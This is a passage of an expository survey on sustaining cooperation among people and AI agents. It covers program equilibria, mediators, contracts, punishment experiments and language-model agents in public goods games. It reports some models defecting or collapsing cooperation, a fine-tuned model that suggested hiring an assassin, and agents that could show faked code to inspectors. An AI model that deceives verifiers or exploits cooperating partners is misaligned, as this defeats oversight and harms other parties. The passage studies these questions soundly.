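Suppose Rose submits a program that gives with probability *x* instead. Bill's program then gives with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. Rose starts from 1, gains 2 if Bill gives and loses 1 if she gives, so on average she receives

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*x*.

This rises with *x* whenever ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.1, she gets 2 by always giving and 1.2 by always keeping. The requirement that 1 − ε exceed 1/2 resembles the threshold for δ when Bill and Rose met every week. Oesterheld showed that this is because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the continuation probability.

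Simulation is harder with three players. A program that simulates each of the other two with probability 0.9 starts 1.8 new simulations on average, each of these starts 1.8 more, and the process may never finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) explains that Tennenholtz had avoided endless runs by allowing only programs without loops. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, limits the number of simulations, but if Rose defects, the program then cannot determine whether she was cheating or punishing someone else. Observers had the same problem when Anna refused to help Carl.

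Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same stream of random numbers. The programs then have the same count of how many rounds of the simulated game have passed, and each can use the history of all those rounds. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without the shared numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, so even here the agents need something in common besides their code.

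### When the code on show is not the code that runs

These results assume that each program can read the other's real code. If Rose can show Bill the matching program while running one that keeps, she gets 3 instead of 2. If Bill thinks the code he sees is genuine with probability *v*, the matching program earns him 2*v* on average, while a program that always keeps earns him 1, so he does better by matching only if *v* is above one half. But if nothing stops Rose from faking, she will fake every time, and Bill has no reason to believe her. A penalty for faking would stop her if *pF* ≥ 1, but someone would have to detect the fake and collect the penalty.

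Inspection can help agents cooperate. Critch and colleagues imagine two organisations that examine each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement adds no enforcement and works only because each organisation is already disposed to cooperate once it knows the other will. But inspection requires access, and Hadfield and Koh point out that companies train the most advanced models in considerable secrecy and that researchers still cannot explain how these models produce their behaviour. A buyer may also want to keep an agent's instructions private because they could reveal the highest price the buyer will pay.

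Like repeated play, readable code leaves open which bargain the agents will reach. Two programs that always keep are still in equilibrium. Rose could submit a program that gives two-thirds of the time, but only if Bill's program always gives to hers, and Bill would still do better to accept than to refuse. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, call the potential of such conditional commitments "essentially unlimited", which includes commitments to lopsided deals. If Bill instead submits a program that gives only on the same terms, both keep. Hadfield and Koh warn of a similar "race to the bottom" when people can choose the preferences of the agents that bargain for them.

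### Copies of the same program

If two shops rent the same language model and give it the same instructions, their agents will probably choose alike, even if neither can read the other's code. Philosophers disagree about whether this similarity gives an agent a reason to cooperate. Much of the argument comes from work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the player's choice.

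Suppose Bill's and Rose's agents are copies that make the same choice with probability *s*. If Bill's agent gives, it can expect 2*s*. If it keeps, it can expect 1 × *s* + 3 × (1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*. By this calculation, giving is better when *s* is above 3/4. Perfect copies always make the same choice, so they get 2 each if they give and 1 each if they keep.

The opposing argument is that Bill's agent cannot affect what Rose's agent does. Keeping earns 1 more whatever the copy chooses. On this view, the calculation is wrong because giving is only evidence that the copy will give and doesn't cause it to. Defenders of cooperation can reply that the two agents are one procedure running twice, so both make whatever choice it returns. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should treat its copy's choice as fixed when it compares its own options. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*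 (2022) starts from the idea that cooperating can make sense even with opponents that are merely similar, a case that the literature on Newcomb's problem had discussed only informally.

A developer who controls both agents can avoid the dispute by telling them to maximise their combined payoff. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) describes a related effect of sharing a network during training. Any change that makes one agent exploit the others makes them all exploit one another, so the exploiter suffers too.

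Both methods fail when agents have separate owners who can adjust them. If Rose adds a line telling her agent to keep, the two agents no longer choose alike. Sharing a model isn't enough to ensure cooperation either. Tewolde and colleagues also paired each model with itself, and the recent ones consistently defected in games played once. Copying agents also makes it harder to track which one did what.

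### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) assume that it reliably follows its announced plan but cannot force anyone to delegate to it. Suppose a mediator promises Bill and Rose that it will give both caps if both delegate, and keep the cap of anyone who delegates alone.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps | Rose delegates |
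|---|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bill delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Bill never does worse by delegating than by keeping, and he does better if Rose delegates too. The mediator needs no record of either player and imposes no fine. But if Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 whether he keeps or delegates, so mutual keeping remains an equilibrium.

The mediator's plan also has to make staying out less profitable than joining. If three members of Fehr and Gächter's project delegate to a mediator that maximises their combined earnings, it contributes everything, because each token it contributes returns 1.2 tokens to the three of them. The fourth member then earns 44 tokens by staying out, instead of the 32 he would earn by joining. To bring him in, the mediator must threaten to contribute nothing unless all four delegate, although carrying out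 the threat would cut the other three from 24 tokens each to 20. Ivanov and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a mediator alongside the agents. When they trained it only to maximise welfare, agents sometimes refused to commit so that they could exploit those who had, and the researchers had to add constraints that made joining worthwhile.

A contract leaves the decision with the players but changes what they receive. In Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, the example is an agreement that a defector pays the other player 1.5. With the caps, this gives:

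| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Bill keeps | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by giving, whatever the other does. Either player can veto the contract, but both would sign it, because each expects 2 with it and 1 without it. Any payment above 1 would work if the players could be sure of collecting it. If they collect it only with probability *p*, the payment of 1.5 deters keeping when 1.5*p* is at least 1, so *p* must be at least two-thirds. This is the same condition as before, *pF* ≥ *g*, except that the fine goes to the victim.

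Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible brings the highest total payoff. This is stronger than the folk theorems, which allow bad outcomes as well as good ones. However, whoever proposes the contract can take the whole gain. Rose could charge Bill a signing fee of 1, leaving him with the 1 he would have had anyway and her with 3. The result also depends on how agents make and accept offers. Under the procedure that Tewolde and colleagues used, everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium, although both contracts and mediators did well in their experiments.

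In the mathematical model, nobody can break a contract, because signing it changes the agents' rewards directly, but a real supplier has to collect the money it is owed. The parties could leave deposits with a program that pays out automatically, but somebody would have to report honestly whether the goods arrived. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis published by the British research agency ARIA, expects agents to negotiate and verify agreements cheaply on people's behalf. Cheap verification would raise *p*, but would not by itself give the victim anything to collect.

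Real contracts also have gaps. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agent contracting over actions must say what it would accept for every combination of actions in every situation. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build agents that fill such gaps with shared norms, as people do. They also note that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. Such an agent may have nothing like money to hand over.

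### Agents trained to care about others

Training could make some of these devices unnecessary. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) lists several methods, including making agents dislike inequality and letting them give away some of their reward. In the simplest version, an agent counts a share *w* of the other's payoff as its own. If its partner gives, giving is worth 2 + 2*w* to the agent and keeping is worth 3. If its partner keeps, giving is worth 3*w* and keeping is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, the agent gives if *w* is above 1/2. Two such agents get 2 each without keeping a record, using a judge or reading each other's code.

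However, a selfish partner gets a payoff of 3 from such an agent and leaves it with nothing. Ivanov and colleagues also doubt that altering rewards solves the original problem. A developer can make self-driving cars take each other's journeys into account, but can't change what the people inside them want, and they may prefer a car that pushes ahead.

Dislike of inequality offers more protection against exploitation. Suppose an agent subtracts α from its payoff for each unit its partner is ahead, and β for each unit it is ahead itself. Against a partner who gives, it values giving at 2 and keeping at 3 − 3β, so it gives if β is above 1/3. Against a partner who keeps, it values giving at −3α and keeping at 1, so it keeps. The agent will cooperate with cooperators and resist exploitation, but only if it can predict whether its partner will give or keep. To do that, it needs a reliable record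 of the partner's past behavior or access to the partner's code.

Competition also threatens cooperation. Suppose a share *x* of agents always give, the rest always keep, and nobody can tell them apart. An agent that gives averages 2*x* and one that keeps averages 1 + 2*x*, so keeping earns 1 more however many others give. Users who care about their own results will switch to agents that keep, until everyone gets 1.

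Tewolde and colleagues simulated this process for games played once, and the more cooperative models, such as OpenAI's older GPT-4o, died out. But they had told every model to maximise its own points, and GPT-4o sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what happens to cooperative behaviour than to trained goodwill. Still, they make a fair point that prosocial training relies on developers or users who want it. A regulator could require the training, but would then have to check its effects, which can be surprising. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that developers had fine-tuned to write insecure code, which also began to suggest that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

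### Whether institutions are still needed

Most developers try to make an agent serve its principal, which is different from making it care about strangers. Suppose ten agents share a computing cluster, and each works faithfully for a different user. Each agent helps its user by adding an extra job, even if the extra jobs together slow everyone down, just as each of Hardin's herdsmen gained by adding a cow.

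*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that safety researchers should therefore evaluate a society of agents as a governed system. Testing each model alone would miss the overloaded cluster. The paper distinguishes sanctions from the arrangements that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and it does not call for more punishment. It proposes experiments that vary the models, the shared resource, the method of enforcement and the ways to repair cooperation after it fails. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly proposes extending alignment research from the model to the roles, incentives and accountability around it.

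These arguments concern what to study and don't show that built-in cooperation must fail. A company running its own agents may need very little beyond a common goal and a way to keep outsiders away. But the devices for cooperation between agents with different owners mostly presuppose institutions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says that cooperation depends on understanding, communication and commitment, which often require additional social structure. For example, Bill can rely on Rose's code only if someone has confirmed that she runs it, and on a contract with her only if someone will enforce it.

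The devices could still make the institution's work much easier. If Rose's agent makes a thousand exchanges a week, a court that punishes cheating has to find out what happened in each disputed one. But an inspector who certifies the agent's program only has to examine it once, and again whenever Rose changes it. This requires a program simple enough to inspect, and the large neural networks inside today's agents are too complex for that.

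## Does punishment pay for itself?

Peer punishment raises a group's welfare, meaning its total earnings, only if the extra cooperation is worth more than the punisher spends and the target loses. Suppose a punisher spends *c* to take *F* from a free-rider, who then contributes Δ more tokens in each of the next *T* rounds. In Fehr and Gächter's four-player project, each contributed token earned the group 0.6 tokens more than it cost, so the punishment pays for itself when

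0.6 × Δ × *T* > *c* + *F*.

A free-rider among three full contributors has 44 tokens. If one of them assigns him three points, she spends 4 tokens and he loses 13.2, so the group loses 17.2. If he then contributes all 20 of his tokens each round, the group gains 12 a round and recovers the loss within two rounds. If he contributes only 5, the group gains 3 a round and takes six rounds to recover it.

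This leaves out people who contribute more because they fear punishment and so are never punished. It also treats the fine as a pure loss. In the experiments the target's tokens usually disappear, whereas the syndic and the accuser in Castellón kept the fines they collected. The experiments therefore overstate the cost of fines that somebody receives, and are a better guide to penalties such as beatings, where no money changes hands.

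### Contributions rise at once, earnings later

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together, and the computer reshuffled the others every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
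| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, participants who had held something back were punished 125 times. In 89% of these cases they contributed more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

Participants punished free-riders even when they had nothing to gain by it, in the last round and in extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter think the reason was anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. The median anger rating was 6 on a seven-point scale, and it fell to 4 when the others had contributed only 3 to 7. Although the encounters were imagined, the ratings match the pattern of actual punishment, which was heaviest for people who fell furthest below the others' average.

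Earnings took longer to recover. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. The fixed groups were earning more by the fourth round and ended about 20% ahead. The reshuffled groups needed nine rounds to earn more and ended about 10% ahead.

The price of punishing rose steeply with its severity, up to 30 tokens for taking all 44 of a free-rider's tokens. In a six-round version in 2002, Fehr and Gächter set a flat price instead, so that each unit spent took three from the target. Contributions rose again, but average earnings fell, according to *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008). The paper cites eight earlier experiments that measured earnings. Punishment lowered earnings in four, made no significant difference in three and raised them in one.

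### Punishing a regular partner

Dreber and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with 104 people from the Boston area. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A player who cooperated paid 1 so that the partner received 2 (or 3, in a second version). A player who defected gained 1 and made the partner lose 1. Some participants also had a third option, paying 1 to make the partner lose 4.

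The option to punish raised the rate of cooperation from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second, but made no significant difference to average earnings in either. In the first version the five people who earned most never punished anyone, and in both versions the people who earned least tended to punish most.

The low earners might have earned less because they met more defectors. To check this, the researchers compared how people responded when a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, which gained them 1 unit, while low earners tended to punish, which cost them 1 unit.

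*When Punishment Pays* objects that the design of Dreber's experiment determined its result. Two players don't need a separate way to punish, because each can stop cooperating with the one person who cheated. In a larger group, a member who stops contributing also hurts everyone who contributed. Dreber's participants also had to give up their turn to punish, whereas Fehr and Gächter's could contribute first and punish afterwards. The objection seems right, but Dreber's result is still useful for understanding pairs. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, gave one player in each pair more power to punish than the other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit. In some circumstances, punishment made defectors more likely to defect again and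 to retaliate.

### Revenge

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, participants learned how much punishment they had received but not who had imposed it, so a free-rider could only guess whom to retaliate against. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which people could retaliate. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, reported that cooperation declined whether group membership stayed the same or changed.

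Retaliation lowers welfare because each act of revenge adds another fee and another fine, and because the fear of it deters people from punishing free-riders, so contributions rise less. In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) let participants take revenge and also punish others for how they had treated third parties. Participants did punish members who had failed to punish a free-rider, which helped to raise contributions, but revenge lowered them by more.

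### Punishing the people who contribute

Some people punish those who contribute more than they do, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

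In some cities, participants punished high contributors as heavily as low ones. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that groups in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly benefited from the common project, while in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens many participants paid to punish people who had contributed more than they had.

The condition (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *g* shows why this is so destructive. Suppose a group punishes free-riders 90% of the time and contributors 10%. If free-riding gains a member 12 tokens, a penalty of 15 is enough to deter it. If the group punishes contributors 60% of the time, the penalty must rise to 40. If it punishes both equally often, the group loses the fees and fines without deterring free-riding.

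Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation, such as disapproval of tax evasion, were weak. In a commentary on the study, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of antisocial punishment to democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points to China as an exception, where participants rarely punished cooperators even though the country scores poorly on democratic rights.

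Sixteen groups of participants are too few to establish what causes the difference. Causation may also run the other way, with antisocial punishment reducing cooperation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* describes an experiment in which the researchers controlled how many people cooperated. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across countries.

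Whether punishment pays for itself depends on the task as well as the place. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the standard game, sanctions again damaged cooperation. In a second version, the group's result depended on its smallest contribution, much as a flood wall protects a village only up to the height of its lowest section. Participants punished less in this version, and they contributed more and earned substantially more with sanctions than without them.

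### More time, and a choice of group

Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to recover its costs. In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of ten and fifty rounds, using groups of three that stayed together. Over ten rounds, groups with punishment earned no more than groups without it, but over fifty rounds they earned significantly more. Once members took the threat seriously, they contributed nearly everything and seldom punished anyone. In the inequality, *T* grew while spending on punishment nearly stopped.

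That experiment had no separate stage for revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let people retaliate by placing few limits on who could punish whom or when. When retaliation was impossible, punishment raised earnings, as in earlier work. When it was possible, there was no evidence that groups' earnings improved over time relative to groups without punishment. A long future is therefore not enough for punishment to pay for itself if free-riders can retaliate.

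Another reply is that people will choose to live with sanctions once they have seen both systems. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 participants choose before each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. About a third began in the group with sanctions. By the end over 90% were in it and contributing almost everything they could, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

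This is good evidence that people can come to prefer a group with sanctions, including people who avoided it at first. The evidence for punishment alone is less clear, because members of that group could also reward each other. Participants could move freely between groups every round, whereas a villager who would have to leave his land, or a worker who would lose her pension, cannot compare groups so easily.

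### Three hundred and sixty versions of the game

Most of these studies varied only one or two features of the game, so it was hard to tell whether their results differed because of the game's length, the cost of punishment or something else. By 2026 there were more than 2,500 papers on punishment in public goods games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026).

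In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025; published in *Science* in April 2026) varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played up to 30 rounds. Depending on the condition, members could also chat, reward each other or see what the others earned. The team tested 360 conditions on 7,100 participants, matching each game that allowed punishment to an otherwise identical one that didn't.

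To compare such different games, the researchers scored each group's earnings on a common scale:

score = (actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

In Fehr and Gächter's project, a group earns 80 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody contributes everything. If 80 tokens counts as 0 and 128 as 1, a group that earns 104 after paying for punishment scores 0.5. Heavy punishment can leave a group with fewer than 80 tokens, which gives it a score below zero.

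The study's first phase covered 320 conditions, with little repetition, to look for patterns. The second tested 40 new conditions on 8 to 12 groups each, which gives more reliable figures for any one game. The table shows results from the second phase.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, as a share of the endowment | 74% | 82% |
| Average earnings score | 0.72 | 0.68 |
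| Score where punishment did most harm | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Score where punishment did most good | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Punishment thus raised contributions but slightly lowered average earnings. Earnings fell by 5.5% in this phase, which could just about be chance, and by a clearer 11% in the first. Across games, the effect ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2026) gives the top of the range as 43%, but that figure comes from the first phase, where the researchers had to pool similar games to estimate it, so the 29% is more reliable.

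The researchers then trained a statistical model on the first phase to predict earnings with punishment in the second, using each game's features and what groups had earned without punishment. The model explained about half of the variation. They asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. The average guesses of the academics and of the public were both barely better than predicting the same average result for every game, and none of the 553 people beat the model.

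The researchers tested which features the model relied on by shuffling the values of one feature at a time among the new games and measuring how much worse its predictions became.

| Feature | Association with the benefit of punishment | Increase in prediction error when shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Players can talk | Consistently positive | 60% |
| Money starts in the common fund, and players choose whether to withdraw it | Positive if they can withdraw any amount, negative if they must withdraw all or nothing | 18% |
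| More rounds | Positive only if players can talk | 11.5% |
| Players can reward each other | Consistently positive | 4.6% |
| Damage done per coin spent on punishment | No clear association | Close to zero |

Communication mattered about three times as much as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets players coordinate, so they don't all punish one free-rider while ignoring another. This explanation fits Hadfield and Weingast's account of law, though the experiment did not test it directly.

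Longer games helped less when players could see each other's earnings. Players may have noticed free-riders doing well and become less willing to enforce the norm. They may also have been able to work out who had punished them and retaliate.

The weak result for the damage per coin is surprising, since earlier work had found a ratio of one to four more effective than others, and Dreber and colleagues chose it for that reason. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have picked up quirks of the first-phase data instead of a general pattern. Shuffling a feature also measures how useful it is for prediction, which is not quite the same as how much changing it would alter the result.

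Even so, this study deserves more weight than any single earlier one, because it compares many games under the same procedures and tests its predictions on new ones. Its results support punishment mainly in groups that can talk and will stay together for some time. Punishment might still help in long games without communication, since the fifty-round games were longer than any in this study. The study also didn't compare societies, so it doesn't show whether a chat window would have helped in the cities where participants punished contributors. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that there was "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings," and recommended that policymakers run experiments in the setting they care about.

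### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that people outside the laboratory seldom make large personal sacrifices to punish free-riders. Experiments show that people will punish each other when given the option, but not that communities rely on such punishment. Guala reviewed anthropologists' reports on small stateless societies and found little evidence of individuals making such sacrifices. People gossiped about offenders, mocked them or moved away from them, all of which demanded little of the punishers. Where penalties were severe, the group had usually agreed on them first, so no individual had to face the offender alone.

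Field studies give his critics some support. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 on the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid other groups for cattle in parties of several hundred men. The Turkana have no central authority to compel anyone to fight, but a man who deserts or hangs back may be beaten by men of his own age group. In Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups that managed forests, and used an experiment to identify members who cooperated if others did. These members spent more time on patrol, and groups with more of them had healthier forests. So people do make real sacrifices to enforce rules outside the laboratory, even when no state prompts them.

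But the Turkana discuss an offence before they punish it, and the forest users patrol under rules their group has agreed. Both cases therefore support Guala's point that punishment in the field is usually organised, though they count against the stronger claim that ordinary people contribute little to it. The same is true of the Japanese villages that hired detectives.

Strangers in a city have no such organisation. In a study published in 2012, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors break minor rules in the Athens metro. Bystanders rebuked about 4% of those who dropped litter and 19% of those who blocked the escalator. Many said they had kept quiet because they feared a hostile response. In a later experiment at a German railway station, the researchers gave some bystanders the chance to refuse help to a person who had littered. Bystanders used this option, and those who had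 it were less likely to confront the litterer directly. Refusing help takes no effort and is harder to retaliate against, which may be why people preferred it. Reputation systems rely on the same kind of penalty.

### When a fine replaces goodwill

The inequality *pF* ≥ *g* assumes that a sanction adds to whatever already keeps people honest. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested a similar assumption at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for coming more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change.

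Late collections about doubled within a few weeks at the centres with the fine. When those centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents did not go back to their earlier habits.

One explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service. Suppose a parent would feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and would give up *m* dollars to avoid that feeling. Before the fine, the parent comes late if the extra time is worth more than *m*. Afterwards the guilt shrinks to *m*′, because the parent is now paying, and coming late is worthwhile if the time is worth more than *F* + *m*′. The fine therefore makes lateness more attractive when

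*F* < *m* − *m*′.

If a $3 fine lowers a parent's guilt about coming late from the equivalent of $8 to $2, the total deterrent falls from $8 to $5. A parent who values the extra time at $6 used to come on time and now comes late. A $10 fine would have deterred that parent, so the result does not show that fines fail in general.

Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation, in which parents at first feared some unknown penalty, such as losing their place, because their contract said nothing about lateness. They then inferred from the small fine that the centre was unlikely to do anything worse. Both explanations can account for why lateness continued after the fine ended. Parents would not forget what they had learned about the centre, and they would not easily go back to seeing the teacher's time as a favour.

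In Castellón, by contrast, small fines seem to have worked because they showed the other farmers that the rule still held. In Haifa the managers added a charge to the monthly bill, which parents could easily take as the price of an extra service. The comparison is only suggestive because the two places differ in many other ways and the Haifa study covered ten centres in one city. But it gives some reason to think a small fine works better when people understand it as a judgement that someone has broken a shared rule.

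## Do artificial agents respond to reputation and sanctions?

A fine deters people who want to keep their money, and it may also make them feel that others disapprove. An artificial agent doesn't care about money or disapproval unless its training or instructions make it do so. When a penalty lowers a reinforcement-learning agent's reward, training changes how the agent behaves. A language model usually learns nothing lasting during an experiment, and the penalty is a line of text reporting a loss of points.

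### Agents that learn from penalties

In 2012 Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis published simulations in which software agents shared a resource under some of Ostrom's principles, written as logical rules that a computer could apply. Institutions that used more of the principles were more likely to keep their members and sustain the resource. But the researchers also programmed how the agents behaved, so the simulations could not show whether an agent would learn to respect such rules.

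In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues studied that question using reinforcement-learning agents that foraged for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came so late that agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished them for it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the results further. This "silly rule" gave agents more offences to practise punishing, which made them better at enforcing the useful rule.

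In 2023 Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues let agents see every punishment in their group. Each agent used this record to learn what the group disapproved of, an ability close to what Hadfield means by normative competence. Norms emerged, and under some conditions they made the group better off. However, Vinitsky's agents had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group, and Köster's earned a reward for punishing an offender. So learning agents can respond to sanctions, but because the designers gave them a reason to punish, these two experiments left out the problem of second-order free-riding.

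Results from reinforcement-learning agents may not carry over to language models. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites work by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning agents coped better with shocks to a resource, while language models coped better with social shocks, such as an adversary joining the group.

### A choice between two groups

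In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Agents also received 20 extra tokens each round, which they could keep or, in the group with sanctions, spend on other members. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. If no one spent tokens on sanctions, each agent earned 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed anything. The agents could not talk to each other, and their prompts gave them no goal.

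The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The figures for humans come from the original experiment.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
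| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The five reasoning versions, in the lower half of the table, contributed less than the four ordinary models. In o1-mini's groups, contributions fell and eventually collapsed. Its output in one round gave the reason that the sanction-free group could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. The o3-mini agents on low and medium settings mostly stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened. There is little evidence for o1-preview and for o3-mini on its high setting because the researchers could afford only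 one run of each.

The table does not show that sanctions made the ordinary models cooperate. GPT-4o-mini contributed almost 15 tokens on average, although it often chose the group without sanctions, and GPT-4o kept up its contributions without punishing anyone. On its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only slightly more than half its tokens. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

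Punishment also reduced what agents earned. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but each punishment destroys four tokens. On the high setting, o3-mini's contributions should have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents earned 37, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed five tokens fewer than Llama but earned more because it lost no tokens to punishment.

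*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) provides a cleaner test by comparing the same game with and without punishment. Punishment slightly lowered the models' contributions, whereas in the human experiments used for comparison it had raised last-round contributions by about twelve tokens. One reason for the difference is that agents who contributed more were punished more. In the condition (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *g*, that makes *q* larger than *p*, so no penalty can deter free-riding. Revenge, which often undermines punishment among people, was not the cause, because how much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no connection with how much it handed out in the next.

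### Six models under the same mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared alternatives to punishment. They used the game with the caps and three other social dilemmas: a public goods game for three players, an investment game that depends on trust, and a game in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

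In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players could see the last three rounds. The researchers tried every combination of models three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed each round. In total, the models made more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 means a group did no better than if everyone had defected, and 1 means it did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

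| | Score with all six models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | not computed |
| Changing partners, with the records of their past partners too | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repeated play worked much better with one partner than with two. On the same scale, the models scored about 0.77 in the two-player game with the caps and 0.33 in the three-player public goods game. This fits the theory, since withholding cooperation is a less targeted threat in larger groups. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

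For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, all of them voted on the proposals, and they then played under the winner. Most proposals were sound. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts made cooperation at least as profitable as defection whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough, since the other models tended to vote for it. Mediation did somewhat worse because GPT-4o and Qwen did not always let the mediator decide for them, even when that was clearly the better choice.

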